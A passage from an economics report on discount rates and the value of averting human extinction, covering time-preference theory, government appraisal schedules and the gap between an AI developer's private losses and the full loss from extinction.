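With δ at zero and η at 1.5, society should save two-thirds of its income. A household earning $60,000 would live on $20,000 to benefit people who would already be richer. Greaves reports that Arrow calculated a similar rate, of more than two-thirds. With δ at 2 per cent, the household would save 40 per cent and live on $36,000.

But a high η also reduces the sacrifice. With η at 3 and δ still at zero, the household saves only a third, because extra money does rich descendants little good. Several economists, including Partha Dasgupta, prefer this solution.

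It does not work for extinction, which determines whether later people live at all. If δ is zero and humanity can expect another thousand years, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth ten years of everyone's present welfare. Arrow would presumably have found that excessive as well. Cowen and Parfit replied that the value of future welfare does not settle how much people must give up for it, and their reply covers this case. A government could limit the sacrifice it asks of the living while still counting the full loss.

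### Putting one's own generation first

Perhaps it is permissible to care more about one's own generation and grandchildren than about strangers in 2500, just as parents may put their own children first. Beckerman and Hepburn (2007), in *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, criticised Nicholas Stern's review of climate economics for ignoring this kind of reason for discounting. They traced the idea to David Hume and thought it probably matched public attitudes around the world.

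Mogensen suggests in *The only ethical argument for positive delta* that moral philosophers may agree on a zero discount rate for welfare because they have neglected the ties that can justify partiality. He defends partiality against two objections from Parfit. The first is that partiality may allow someone to help a friend before a stranger, but gives no reason to discount grave harms done to the stranger. This objection applies to AI developers, who are imposing a risk of death on people, not merely choosing whom to help first.

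Parfit's second objection was that ties do not keep weakening at a steady rate. Hardly anyone feels closer to the people of 2500 than to those of 3000. Suppose concern halves with each 30-year generation, equivalent to a δ of about 2.3 per cent a year, but never falls below 1 per cent of its present level. It reaches that floor after about 200 years, and the next million years count as much as 10,000 years of welfare today. Without the floor, all welfare after year 200 counts as much as about five months today. Partiality can justify favouring the near future, but it is a poor argument for a constant δ.

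### Stern and Nordhaus

Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Discounting disentangled*, place Stern and William Nordhaus at opposite ends of the debate over climate policy. Stern based his rate of 1.4 per cent on ethics, while Nordhaus based his long-run rate of 4.5 per cent on what people and markets do. Millner and Heal (2021), in *Choosing the Future*, likewise describe market prices and ethics as the two dominant approaches to choosing a rate.

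Supporters of the market approach argue that a democratic government should follow its citizens' preferences, including their impatience, but that impatience, δ, cannot be inferred from market returns alone. If capital returns 5 per cent and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the formula holds both with δ at zero and η at 2.5 and with δ at 3 per cent and η at 1. A life 200 years from now has full weight in the first case and less than 0.3 per cent of that weight in the second.

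Studies of individuals do not narrow the range of discount rates. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) cites a review of experiments in which adults discounted the future by an average of 33 per cent a year, while models of whole economies typically use about 5 per cent. Moreover, someone who spends her bonus now instead of saving it is making a choice about her own life. Her choice does not imply that her great-granddaughter, who has no say in the matter, counts for less than she does.

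### The trouble with an endless future

A more technical argument for a positive δ comes from theorems about endless sequences of generations. If a history has one unit of welfare in year 1 and none in any other year, and all years matter equally, then moving that unit to year 2, year 1,000 or any later year makes the history no better or worse. As the unit moves later without limit, the history comes to resemble one with no welfare at all. If small changes in a history never cause a jump in its ranking, the unit must then be worth nothing, even though it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

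Tjalling Koopmans showed in 1960 that apparently reasonable conditions like these require some priority for earlier welfare, and Peter Diamond proved a related conflict in 1965. In 2003, Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved that, even without the condition ruling out jumps, no formula can assign a number to every endless history while treating generations equally and counting every gain to any generation as an improvement.

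One response is to rank outcomes without assigning them numbers. Greaves cites a proof by Lars-Gunnar Svensson that a complete ranking can treat generations equally if it need not be continuous. She thinks the most powerful response in practice is perhaps Dasgupta's, that even if the theorems require a positive δ, a tiny one is enough. The theorems give no reason to prefer 1 per cent to a rate with a hundred zeros after the decimal point. Humanity will also probably not last for ever, and with a constant yearly risk of extinction and a ceiling on yearly welfare, the expected total is finite even when δ is zero.

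### What economists recommend

In 2014, Drupp and colleagues wrote to 627 people who had published on discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. They asked what discount rate an international organisation should use for public projects whose effects last more than a century, and 185 people gave figures.

| | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 1.1% | 1.5 points | 0 to 8% |
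| Overall discount rate | 2% | 2.3% | 1.6 points | 0 to 10% |

The most common answer for δ was zero, and 38 per cent of respondents gave 0.1 per cent or less. These answers do not support the UN climate panel's earlier description of a broad consensus for zero or nearly zero. At the median δ, 8 billion people living 200 years from now count as much as about 3 billion people living now, and at the mean, as much as about 900 million.

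Respondents agreed more about the overall rate. More than three-quarters found 2 per cent acceptable, and 92 per cent would accept some rate between 1 and 3 per cent. That agreement is of little use in assessing extinction, because very different values of δ can again produce the same overall rate.

Most respondents did not simply apply δ + ηg. Their mean answers for δ, η and g would give a rate of 3.4 per cent, about a percentage point higher than the mean rate they recommended. Four-fifths thought both ethics and market returns should play a part. Those who relied only on market returns tended to recommend rates about 2 percentage points higher than those who relied only on ethics. A later survey by members of the same team, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, included philosophers and found a similar pattern of agreement on policy but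 not on the reasons for it.

### A planner who also listens to later generations

A planner who consults only the living runs into difficulty when they disagree about how much to discount the future. Suppose one citizen gives the next period 0.9 times the weight of this one, and another gives it 0.5 times. The average is 0.7. For the period after that, their weights are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53. A constant discount rate would require 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49. A planner who uses the averages will therefore revise its plans as time passes, even if nothing unexpected happens. Economists have shown that, in general, the planner can keep a constant rate only by adopting one citizen's rate and ignoring everyone else's.

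*Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (Feng and Ke 2018) avoids this result by including the preferences of people not yet born. Its planner must prefer one plan to another whenever all present and future people do. The planner adds up their preferences, giving each person some weight.

In a hypothetical family, each generation starts with a weight of 1 for its own period and halves the weight for each later one. The first generation gives three periods weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The second gives the second and third periods weights of 1 and 0.5, and ignores the first because it is over. The third gives weight only to the third period, with a weight of 1. If a planner counts the first generation in full, the second at 0.3 and the third at 0.24, the second period has a total weight of 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. The third has 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.24 = 0.64, which is 0.8 × 0.8. The planner gives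 each period 0.8 of the weight of the one before, although every member of the family would give it only 0.5.

When many families share the same tastes, Feng and Ke's planner need only be more patient than the least patient person. If tastes differ, as they almost always do, and the horizon is long enough, the planner must be more patient than the most patient person is about the distant future. This is because the planner must then apply the same discount rate to each person's tastes, and counting a person's descendants can only make the planner more patient than that person. Feng and Ke conclude that this supports a social discount rate near zero.

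But their model assumes that every generation will exist, whatever the planner does. A government can use it to decide how much debt or waste to leave behind. Applying it to extinction would require counting the preferences of people who would never exist if humanity died out, which brings back the dispute about whether such people can lose anything.

### When extinction risk belongs in the rate

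The Stern Review discounts the welfare of later generations by 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that nobody will be there to benefit. This is a sound reason to discount the future benefits of a sea wall, because a sea wall has no effect on whether humanity dies out.

For a project that changes the extinction hazard h, the same method is circular. The right rate depends on whether the project goes ahead, and the case for going ahead depends on the rate. The solution is to take h out of the discount rate and calculate survival directly:

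V = Σ e^(−δt) · Sₜ · uₜ, where Sₜ = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₜ)

Here uₜ is welfare in year t if humanity survives, and Sₜ is the probability that it does. An analyst calculates V from each year's hazards without the project, then with it, and subtracts the first result from the second.

Suppose the annual extinction hazard h is permanently 0.1 per cent, and AI adds 1 percentage point to it for the next 20 years. Welfare is constant while humanity survives, and δ is zero. Humanity then has about an 80 per cent chance of surviving the 20 years, and its expected future welfare equals about 820 years at today's level. A programme that removed the AI hazard would raise this to 1,000 years, a gain of about 180.

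If the analyst leaves today's total hazard of 1.1 per cent in the discount rate and applies it to the years gained, the gain shrinks to about 13 years. Doing so counts the AI danger twice, because the gain already allows for the chance of extinction. It also treats a 20-year danger as permanent.

| AI hazard per year, for 20 years | Gain from removing it | Gain if today's hazard stays in the discount rate |
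|---|---|---|
| 1% | 180 years | 13 years |
| 2% | 327 years | 12 years |
| 5% | 627 years | 8 years |

As with a discount rate taken from the bond market, a greater danger makes prevention look less valuable.

### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner argue that real people may respond to extinction risk in much the same way. Their model has two kinds of death. Each person dies in a given year with probability m, and humanity as a whole dies out with probability h. Leaving aside all other causes of impatience, someone who cares only about her own life gives next year a weight of

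(1 − h)(1 − m)

With m at 1 per cent and h at 0.1 per cent, she discounts next year by about 1.1 per cent, since the kind of death she faces makes no difference to her.

Someone who cares equally about all her descendants has less reason to be impatient. In a family of constant size, births replace deaths, so somebody is still there to enjoy what she saves. The weight is then (1 − h), and her discount rate is only 0.1 per cent. Growiec and Prettner also consider concern that depends on shared genes. A child carries only half of each parent's genes, so births then make up for only part of the risk of individual death.

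No number of births can make up for extinction. If the perceived hazard rises from 0.1 to 1 per cent, a selfish person's discount rate goes from 1.1 to 2 per cent, while that of a person who cares about her descendants goes from 0.1 to 1 per cent. Both rates rise by about the same amount, but hers becomes ten times as high. The rates in the model depend on the hazard people believe in, and Growiec and Prettner think most political decisions treat it as roughly zero. They warn that persuading people of the danger could backfire by making them less willing to invest in the future, including in their own survival.

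They allow one exception. People who believe that a measure will lower the hazard can approve it and become more patient again. The possible examples they give are pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities and funding some kinds of safety research.

The exception covers most prevention, since people who pay to prevent extinction normally expect the payment to help. The model gives discount rates but does not include a decision about how much to spend on prevention, so it cannot show that a greater danger makes prevention less worthwhile. The gains from removing the whole AI hazard (180, 327 and 627 years) show the opposite, as does Growiec and Prettner's own case for large safety spending in *The Economics of p(doom)*.

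The paradox still applies to investments that do nothing about the hazard, such as schools and railways, and to slow work on safety. A research programme that needs 30 years to produce results has a 74 per cent chance of finishing before extinction if the hazard is 1 per cent a year, but only a 21 per cent chance if it is 5 per cent. This is a reason to look for faster measures, but not necessarily to spend less overall.

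A small reduction in risk is also worth less when the overall risk is large. In the 20-year example, cutting the AI hazard by half a percentage point a year is worth about 85 years of today's welfare if the hazard starts at 1 per cent, but only about 38 if it starts at 5 per cent, because the people it saves are more likely to die anyway. One developer's precautions are therefore worth less when its rivals are reckless, even though the danger is greater.

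## Declining discount rates in government appraisal

Governments have to choose a discount rate even though economists still disagree about what it should be. Several have chosen a rate that falls over longer time horizons, for a reason Martin Weitzman gave in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998).

### Averaging weights instead of rates

Suppose the right discount rate is either 1 or 7 per cent, with even odds, and will never change. Weitzman argued that an analyst should average the weights applied to future benefits, rather than the rates. With continuous compounding, $1,000 due in 100 years is worth $368 today at 1 per cent and 91 cents at 7 per cent, which averages about $184. At the average rate of 4 per cent, it would be worth only $18.

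The effective rate R for a benefit t years away is the single rate that gives the average weight:

e^(−Rt) = ½e^(−0.01t) + ½e^(−0.07t)

| Years from now | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | 0.932 | 0.961 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.6% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.0009 | 0.184 | 1.7% |
| 500 | 0.0067 | Almost 0 | 0.0034 | 1.1% |

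After a century or so, the 7 per cent case contributes almost nothing to the average, so the average weight is about half the weight at 1 per cent. Over 500 years, that halving adds only about 0.14 percentage points to the annual rate.

The argument depends on the uncertainty persisting. If a new coin toss each year set the rate at 1 or 7 per cent, high and low years would largely offset each other, and the effective rate would stay just under 4 per cent over any time horizon.

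### The Weitzman–Gollier puzzle

In 2004 the French economist Christian Gollier reversed the calculation by averaging what a dollar invested today would be worth in the future. Over 100 years, $100 grows to $272 at 1 per cent and to about $109,700 at 7 per cent. The average is about $55,000, equivalent to a return of 6.3 per cent a year. Over longer periods the 7 per cent case dominates the average, so the effective rate rises towards 7 per cent instead of falling towards 1.

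The two methods can lead to opposite decisions. If a public project costs $100 now and pays $10,000 in 100 years, the payment is worth about $1,840 today under Weitzman's method, so the government should fund the project. Under Gollier's method, $100 left in the market would grow to an expected $55,000 over that time, so the government should reject the project.

Gollier and Weitzman resolved the puzzle in *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted When Discount Rates Are Uncertain?* (2010). Neither method had accounted for how much people would need the money. If people save sensibly and the curvature η is 1, a century of 7 per cent returns leaves them about 400 times richer than a century of 1 per cent returns, so an extra dollar does them about a four-hundredth as much good.

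In the poorer world, the project pays about $9,700 more than the market would have. In the richer world it pays about $99,700 less, but that loss matters only as much as losing $247 would in the poorer world, so the government should build the project. Once the analyst weights each dollar by the good it does, both methods agree and the discount rate falls with time. When η is 1, the result is exactly Weitzman's. Other values of η change the weight given to each world, but the effective rate still falls towards the lowest possible one.

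### The British schedule

The Green Book, the UK government's manual for judging its own proposals, adopted declining rates in 2003. Its schedule began at 3.5 per cent and fell in steps to 1 per cent after 300 years. HM Treasury's guidance *Discounting* (February 2026) gave the standard rates only up to year 125 and justified the decline by citing uncertainty about the values used to calculate the rate.

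In this report's symbols, the starting rate was

r = δ + ηg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

where L is an allowance for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury described L as covering unpredictable risks that appraisals normally leave out, such as natural disasters unconnected with the project. It also included a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with incomes. The allowance mixed existential risk with the risks of individual death and obsolescence, in unstated proportions, so nobody can extract an official estimate of the extinction hazard from it.

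In the independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, commissioned by the Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommended a lower starting rate of 3 per cent. They kept δ at 0.5 per cent, raised η to 1.25 and cut expected growth to 1.5 per cent. They then subtracted half a percentage point for the possibility of rare economic disasters, which gave 1.875 per cent. After comparing this with survey answers, foreign guidance and the yields on inflation-linked government bonds, they settled on 2 per cent. They added 1 percentage point for the risk that a typical project's benefits will be lowest when people are poorest.

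Their discount rate still includes an L of 1 per cent, but L now stands for the risk to a project's benefits, and the rate has no separate term for extinction.

Freeman and Groom also re-estimated the decline, using British consumption data from 1830 to 2025. Ordinary ups and downs in growth were too small and short-lived to produce much of one. It came mainly from uncertainty about whether the economy might settle into a long period of slow growth, the lasting kind of uncertainty that Weitzman's argument needs. They recommended these rates:

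| | Years 1–30 | Years 31–75 | Years 76–125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green Book, February 2026 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Recommended, June 2026 | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.25% |
| Recommended for "social insurance" | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.75% |

Social insurance here means projects, such as pandemic preparation, that help most when society is in severe trouble. For anything beyond year 125, the review recommends replacing the schedule with an explicit welfare analysis, because even very small errors in the rate have very large effects over such long periods.

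The Treasury announced the cut to 3 per cent in September, saying the aim was to give transport, housing and social infrastructure a "fairer hearing", as Parashuraman reported for Reuters. The government confirmed the cut in its autumn Budget. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and will review the rate every five years.

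### France, Norway and the United States

France adopted a declining schedule in 2005, with a rate of 4 per cent for the first 30 years that then falls gradually towards 2 per cent. In 2021 its official guidance moved to 3.2 per cent for a project of average risk, which is a risk-free rate of 1.2 per cent plus a risk premium of 2 points. Norway's finance ministry chose 4 per cent for the first 40 years, 3 per cent up to year 75 and 2 per cent after that, and kept those rates in its 2021 circular.

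In the United States, the budget office's Circular A-4 sets out how agencies should assess proposed regulations. The 2003 version requires them to discount future costs and benefits at both 3 and 7 per cent. The lower rate came from returns on government debt and the higher from pre-tax returns on private capital. For rules with important effects on later generations, agencies may add a calculation at a positive rate below 3 per cent.

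A revision in November 2023 replaced the two rates with 2 per cent and provided for lower rates in the distant future. In January 2025, President Trump ordered the budget office to revoke it and restore the 2003 version. A benefit due in 100 years has a weight of 0.14 at 2 per cent, about 120 times its weight of 0.0012 at 7 per cent.

### What an endless future is worth

These schedules discount each year at the rate set for that year. Under the older British schedule, a benefit in year 301 is discounted at 3.5 per cent for the first 30 years, 3 per cent for the next 45 and so on, which gives it a weight of 0.0014. Discounting it at 1 per cent for all 301 years would give a weight of 0.05.

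An endless future with constant yearly welfare then has the following value, counted in years of present welfare and starting next year:

| Period | Rate | Value under the schedule | Value at a flat 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–30 | 3.5% | 18.39 | 18.39 |
| Years 31–75 | 3.0% | 8.74 | 8.01 |
| Years 76–125 | 2.5% | 2.67 | 1.78 |
| Years 126–200 | 2.0% | 1.06 | 0.36 |
| Years 201–300 | 1.5% | 0.32 | 0.03 |
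| After year 300 | 1.0% | 0.14 | 0.001 |
| **Total** | | **31.3** | **28.6** |

At a flat 3.5 per cent, the years after year 300 are together worth about eight hours of present welfare. The falling rate makes them about 150 times as valuable, but still worth only 51 days. It adds less than three years of present welfare to the value of the whole future, and about 92 per cent of the future's value still lies in the first century.

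The same schedule can change the decision on a project whose effects come late. Timber worth £1 million in 120 years is worth about £16,000 today at a flat 3.5 per cent and £31,000 under the schedule. A nuclear waste leak that would cost £1 billion in 200 years counts as a loss of £1 million at the flat rate and £6.2 million under the schedule, so a government might pay £3 million for a stronger container under the schedule but not at the flat rate. If extinction came soon, it would take away the next few decades as well as the distant future, and a money discount rate puts most of the value in the next few decades.

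Other countries' schedules give similar totals. The recommended British rates and the Norwegian ones are extended here at their last value.

| Schedule | Value of an endless constant future |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2003 schedule | 31 years |
| United Kingdom, recommended in 2026 | 37 years |
| France, 3.2% held for ever | 31 years |
| Norway | 28 years |
| United States, 2003 version at 3% | 33 years |
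| United States, 2003 version at 7% | 14 years |
| United States, 2% held for ever | 50 years |

The recommended British rates start lower than those in the 2003 schedule, but they give less weight to people living more than about 240 years from now. This is because they would level off at 2.25 per cent, whereas the 2003 rates fell to 1 per cent. Under the recommended rates, everything after year 300 would count for about as much as 15 days at present.

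Removing pure time preference (δ) makes less difference than one might expect. The February guidance required officials to repeat long-term appraisals with δ at zero, using rates that fell from 3 per cent to 0.86 per cent. Because those rates still include ηg and L, an equal annual benefit that continues forever is worth about 38 years of that benefit. Freeman and Groom recommended ending this repeat calculation. They preferred that officials publish the undiscounted benefits for each year, so that people could debate fairness between generations separately.

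### A separate rate for health and life

HM Treasury partly avoided the error of discounting lives like money by using a rate of 1.5 per cent for effects on life and health, which leaves out ηg, the term for rising incomes. The rate declined to 1.071 per cent after year 75. If it stayed at that level for ever, an endless future would be worth about 79 undiscounted years.

Freeman and Groom would drop the separate rate. Officials would instead apply the ordinary rate to the money values of health benefits and let those values rise over time, as the value of a statistical life does in the earlier example.

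With the recommended rates, the result over very long periods depends on how fast the money value of health rises. If it rises by 2 per cent a year for ever, an endless future is worth about 300 years. At 1.5 per cent, it is worth about 103. The higher figure is hard to defend. The recommended rates fall over time partly because economic growth may be slow, and slow growth would also hold back the money value of health.

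The social-insurance rates would raise the value of an endless future to about 102 years. They suit work to prevent an AI disaster that would leave many survivors in poverty, because money does more good when people are poor. This reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because there would be no survivors to help.

### Schedules that would make survival count

A discount-rate schedule substantially changes the value of humanity's survival only if it reaches a very low rate early. Suppose the rate starts at 3.5 per cent and then drops permanently to 0.1 per cent.

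| Year after which the rate drops | Value of an endless constant future |
|---|---|
| 30 | 375 years |
| 75 | 102 years |
| 125 | 42 years |
| 300 | 29 years |

If the discount rate stays at 3.5 per cent for 300 years, later years carry so little weight that cutting the rate to 0.1 per cent from then on barely matters. The 2003 British schedule uses a rate of 1 per cent after year 300. That rate would have to be about 0.0045 per cent for the years after 300 to count as much as the first 300.

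For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what rate they would use to discount the costs and benefits of dealing with climate change. He treated the spread of their answers as uncertainty about the right rate, and suggested about 4 per cent for the first five years, 3 per cent up to year 25, 2 per cent up to year 75, 1 per cent up to year 300 and zero after that. Under this schedule, the first 300 years are worth about 46 years of present welfare. Each later year is worth 1.8 per cent of a present one, so another million years adds about 18,000 years of present welfare.

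The case for a declining rate depends on why the economists Weitzman surveyed disagreed. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom argued in *Positively Gamma Discounting* (2015) that if the answers are forecasts of the same unknown number, combining many of them should leave less uncertainty than the spread suggests, so the rate should fall more slowly. If the answers express different moral views, their average is more like the result of a vote than an estimate of an unknown rate, and Weitzman's argument needs some other justification.

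The averaging is easier to defend when the uncertainty is about the extinction hazard. Suppose the hazard is equally likely to be 0.01 or 1 per cent a year, and δ is zero. Humanity's chance of surviving 500 years is 95 per cent in the first case and 0.7 per cent in the second, or about 48 per cent on average. Humanity can expect about 10,000 more years in the first case and 100 in the second, an average of 5,050. At the average hazard of about 0.5 per cent, it could expect only about 200. Gollier's puzzle does not arise here, because the calculation averages survival probabilities and involves no investment returns.

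### Projects that change who will exist

Official schedules share the limit Greaves described, because they take the future population as given. The allowance L is the same whether or not a project makes a catastrophe less likely, so officials must count any effect on humanity's survival among the project's benefits.

Freeman and Groom recommend explicit welfare analysis for projects too large or too long-lasting for a standard discount rate, including those that might change the growth rate of the whole economy. An analyst could use the survival term from the earlier formula in such an analysis. With their δ of 0.5 per cent and a background extinction hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, an endless stream of constant welfare is worth about 167 years of present welfare, compared with 37 years under their ordinary schedule.

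The choice between the ordinary schedule and the welfare analysis could decide whether a safety rule passes. Under the ordinary schedule, a rule that reduced everyone's welfare by 1 per cent for ten years would need to cut the risk of immediate extinction by about 0.23 percentage points to be worthwhile. Under the welfare analysis, a cut of about 0.06 points would be enough. Both figures leave out any other benefits of the rule.

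In a passage on the environment, the same review recommends real options methods for irreversible outcomes such as extinction. These methods value the ability to decide later, with better information. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of a gain of 10 and a 10 per cent chance of a permanent loss of 50. Its expected value is 4, so a simple appraisal would support releasing it now. If one year of testing would reveal which outcome to expect, the government could wait and release it only if it was safe. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, waiting has an expected value of about 8.7.

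### Decisions that never reach an appraiser

Even a perfect method would apply only to what a government proposes to do. The Green Book covers public investments, policies and regulations, and Circular A-4 covers federal regulations. A company's decision to train a more dangerous AI system is none of these, so no official has to compare the company's expected profits with the risk to everyone else.

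A government that wanted to restrict the company would have to appraise the restriction. Its officials would compare the cost of delaying useful AI with the benefit of a lower risk, and the discount rate could determine which is greater. If no department proposes a restriction, the company can go ahead without anyone making that comparison.

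## How large the gap is between developers' losses and the full loss

A company deciding alone will compare its expected profits with its own possible losses. Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion and its next AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction. Its shareholders face an expected loss of $10 billion. The valuation is illustrative, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that a stock market listing could value Anthropic at $2 trillion.

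A loss of that size is easy to outweigh. If the system raises the company's value to a little over $1.01 trillion whenever humanity survives, the shareholders gain on average.

### The people who decide

The people who run the company would die too. If a hundred executives, directors and senior engineers each value their life at $10 million, the usual US figure, their deaths add $1 billion to the possible loss and $10 million to the expected loss, a thousandth of the shareholders' part. Rich people pay more to avoid risks, but each of the hundred would have to value their life at $10 billion to match the shareholders' loss.

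Fear of death may not hold developers back much either. In a slide presentation, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers selfish people who can have 10 per cent economic growth if they accept a one-off risk that AI kills everyone. With the curvature η at 1, they accept a risk of up to 33 per cent. With η at 2 or 3, extra consumption soon loses most of its value, and they accept 2 per cent at most. But if faster growth also brings cures that halve death rates, they accept about 25 per cent even with η at 3, because they don't care whether cancer or AI kills them. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are among the less cautious.

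### World wealth and Posner's estimate

Extinction would also wipe out the value of everything other people own. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, put a money value on extinction so they could rank scenarios in which people lose control of AI. They averaged total world wealth, which the bank UBS puts at $487 trillion, and a $600 trillion estimate from *Catastrophe* (2004) by the American judge Richard Posner, to get $543.5 trillion. Posner valued a life at only $50,000, so his total implies 12 billion lives, nearly twice the world's population when he wrote.

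A 1 per cent chance of losing the world's wealth is an expected loss of about $4.9 trillion, 487 times the shareholders' loss. But most of what people would lose by dying is not property. World wealth comes to about $61,000 per person, which leaves out future wages and the value people place on being alive. By this measure, the death of someone who owns nothing adds nothing to the loss.

The method also makes extinction look too close to smaller disasters. Stix and colleagues put the cost of a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 at $14.4 trillion, so extinction is only about 38 times as bad by this measure. But COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people, and extinction would kill over a thousand times as many. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic impact may not be the perfect measure of severity.

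### Pricing the lives of living people

At $10 million each, 8 billion lives are worth $80,000 trillion, so a 1 per cent risk of losing them all is an expected loss of $800 trillion. That is about seven times what the world produces in a year. The $10 million figure reflects what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death, and most people are much poorer, so a figure based on what people worldwide will pay would be lower.

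Adjusting for income depends on how much the value of a statistical life (VSL) changes as people get richer. Danial Lashkari's *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* cites estimates that the VSL rises by between 0.5 and 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. World output per person is about $13,900, or 16 per cent of the US figure of $85,000. At the upper estimate, where the VSL rises in proportion to income, the world average is about $1.6 million, the total for 8 billion people is about $13,100 trillion, and the expected loss is $131 trillion. At the lower estimate of 0.5 per cent, the average is about $4 million and the expected loss is about $324 trillion.

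Adjusting the value of a statistical life (VSL) to each person's income would make a death in Malawi count for a small fraction of a death in the United States. Using the world average income for everyone avoids this and, if the VSL is proportional to income, leaves the total unchanged.

Both versions treat a 1 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 80 million people. Parfit's reasoning about the two wars counts against that, and Lashkari raises a similar doubt when he asks whether human extinction is just the death of all individuals. Both versions also leave out what living people would pay for humanity to continue after their own deaths.

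### Adding the unborn

How much the unborn stand to lose depends on how many years they would live compared with people alive today. Suppose population and yearly welfare stay constant, and today's people die at a constant rate over 80 years. After t years, people alive today make up 1 − t/80 of the population, and people born since make up the rest.

Let r be the yearly discount rate on welfare, which leaves out any allowance for rising incomes. The living's remaining lives, measured in years of the whole population's present welfare, are worth

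L = ∫₀⁸⁰ (1 − t/80) · e^(−rt) dt = 1/r − (1 − e^(−80r)) / (80r²)

The whole future is worth 1/r, as in the earlier sum for an endless future, so the unborn's part is what remains:

U = (1 − e^(−80r)) / (80r²)

At 1 per cent, the whole future is worth 100 years. The unborn's share is 0.551 ÷ 0.008, or about 68.8 years, which is about 2.2 times the 31.2 years left for the living.

Without discounting, people alive today would lose an average of 40 years each to extinction. Humanity is roughly 300,000 years old, so if it would otherwise last a million years in all, extinction now would take away 700,000 years. People not yet born would bear the loss of all but 40 of those years.

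| Discount rate on welfare | Living people's part | The unborn's part | Unborn ÷ living |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 20.7 years | 12.6 years | 0.6 |
| 1% | 31.2 years | 68.8 years | 2.2 |
| 0.1% | 39 years | 961 years | 25 |
| None, for 700,000 years | 40 years | 699,960 years | 17,500 |

Multiplying the income-adjusted value of living people's lives by these ratios gives a money value for the lives of the unborn. In the table below, the value of lives replaces the value of wealth, because the VSL already covers what people would have bought with their wealth.

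| What counts | Loss from extinction | Expected loss at 1% risk | Multiple of the developer's equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's equity | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1 |
| Equity and 100 decision-makers' lives | $1.001 trillion | $10.01 billion | 1.001 |
| World wealth | $487 trillion | $4.9 trillion | 487 |
| Living people at $10 million each | $80,000 trillion | $800 trillion | 80,000 |
| Living people, adjusted for income | $13,100 trillion | $131 trillion | 13,100 |
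| Adjusted figure plus the unborn at 3% | $21,100 trillion | $211 trillion | 21,100 |
| Adjusted figure plus the unborn at 1% | $42,000 trillion | $420 trillion | 42,000 |
| Adjusted figure plus the unborn at 0.1% | $336,000 trillion | $3,360 trillion | 336,000 |
| Adjusted figure plus the unborn, undiscounted | $229 million trillion | $2.3 million trillion | 229 million |

Counting the lives of everyone now alive, rather than only the developer's equity, multiplies the expected loss by about 13,000. Counting the unborn multiplies it again by 1.6 at a rate of 3 per cent, 3.2 at 1 per cent and 26 at 0.1 per cent. Measured by these multipliers, most of the gap exists before the unborn are counted. Including them would multiply the loss by another 13,000 only if the rate fell to about 0.0002 per cent. Even on a strict person-affecting view, which excludes the last four rows, the developer bears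 less than a ten-thousandth of the loss.

Measured in dollars, the unborn have a larger stake than the living at any discount rate below about 2 per cent. A developer that had to pay for the expected deaths of living people would face 62 per cent of the full loss at a discount rate of 3 per cent, 31 per cent at 1 per cent and 4 per cent at 0.1 per cent. A developer that stands to lose only its own equity faces less than 0.005 per cent of the full loss at any of these rates.

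### How much the living should spend

An expected loss of $131 trillion does not mean the world should spend that much on safety, because spending may remove only part of the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, tries to work out the right amount. He starts with COVID-19, when Americans gave up about 4 per cent of GDP to limit a disease with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. He grants that 4 per cent may not have been the right response, but many experts think AI is at least as dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's output per person.

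In his model, a typical person with income y spends x on safety and consumes the rest. At the end of the period, humanity dies out with probability p(x) or survives, in which case the person enjoys a future worth V. The best x makes this sum as large as possible:

u(y − x) + (1 − p(x)) · β · V

Here β discounts the future for the length of the period. The person should keep spending until the last dollar costs as much welfare now as it adds to expected welfare later. If s is the share of income spent on safety, Jones shows that this happens when

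s / (1 − s) = e · p · v

where e is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 per cent more, p is the remaining risk, and v is the value of the person's remaining life in years of consumption. At $10 million a life and $56,000 of consumption a year, v is about 180. With e at a cautious 0.01 and p at 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

The full calculation needs an assumption about what money can achieve. Jones writes the risk as

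p(x) = p₀ · [(1 − φ) + φ · e^(−αx)]

where p₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how well spending works. In this formula, e is the usual mathematical constant. His baseline has a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years. Unlimited spending could remove half of it, and one whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. He sets η at 2 and discounts the future by about 1 per cent a year. He also counts only 30 of a 40-year-old's remaining 40 years, since the first ten pass before the danger arrives.

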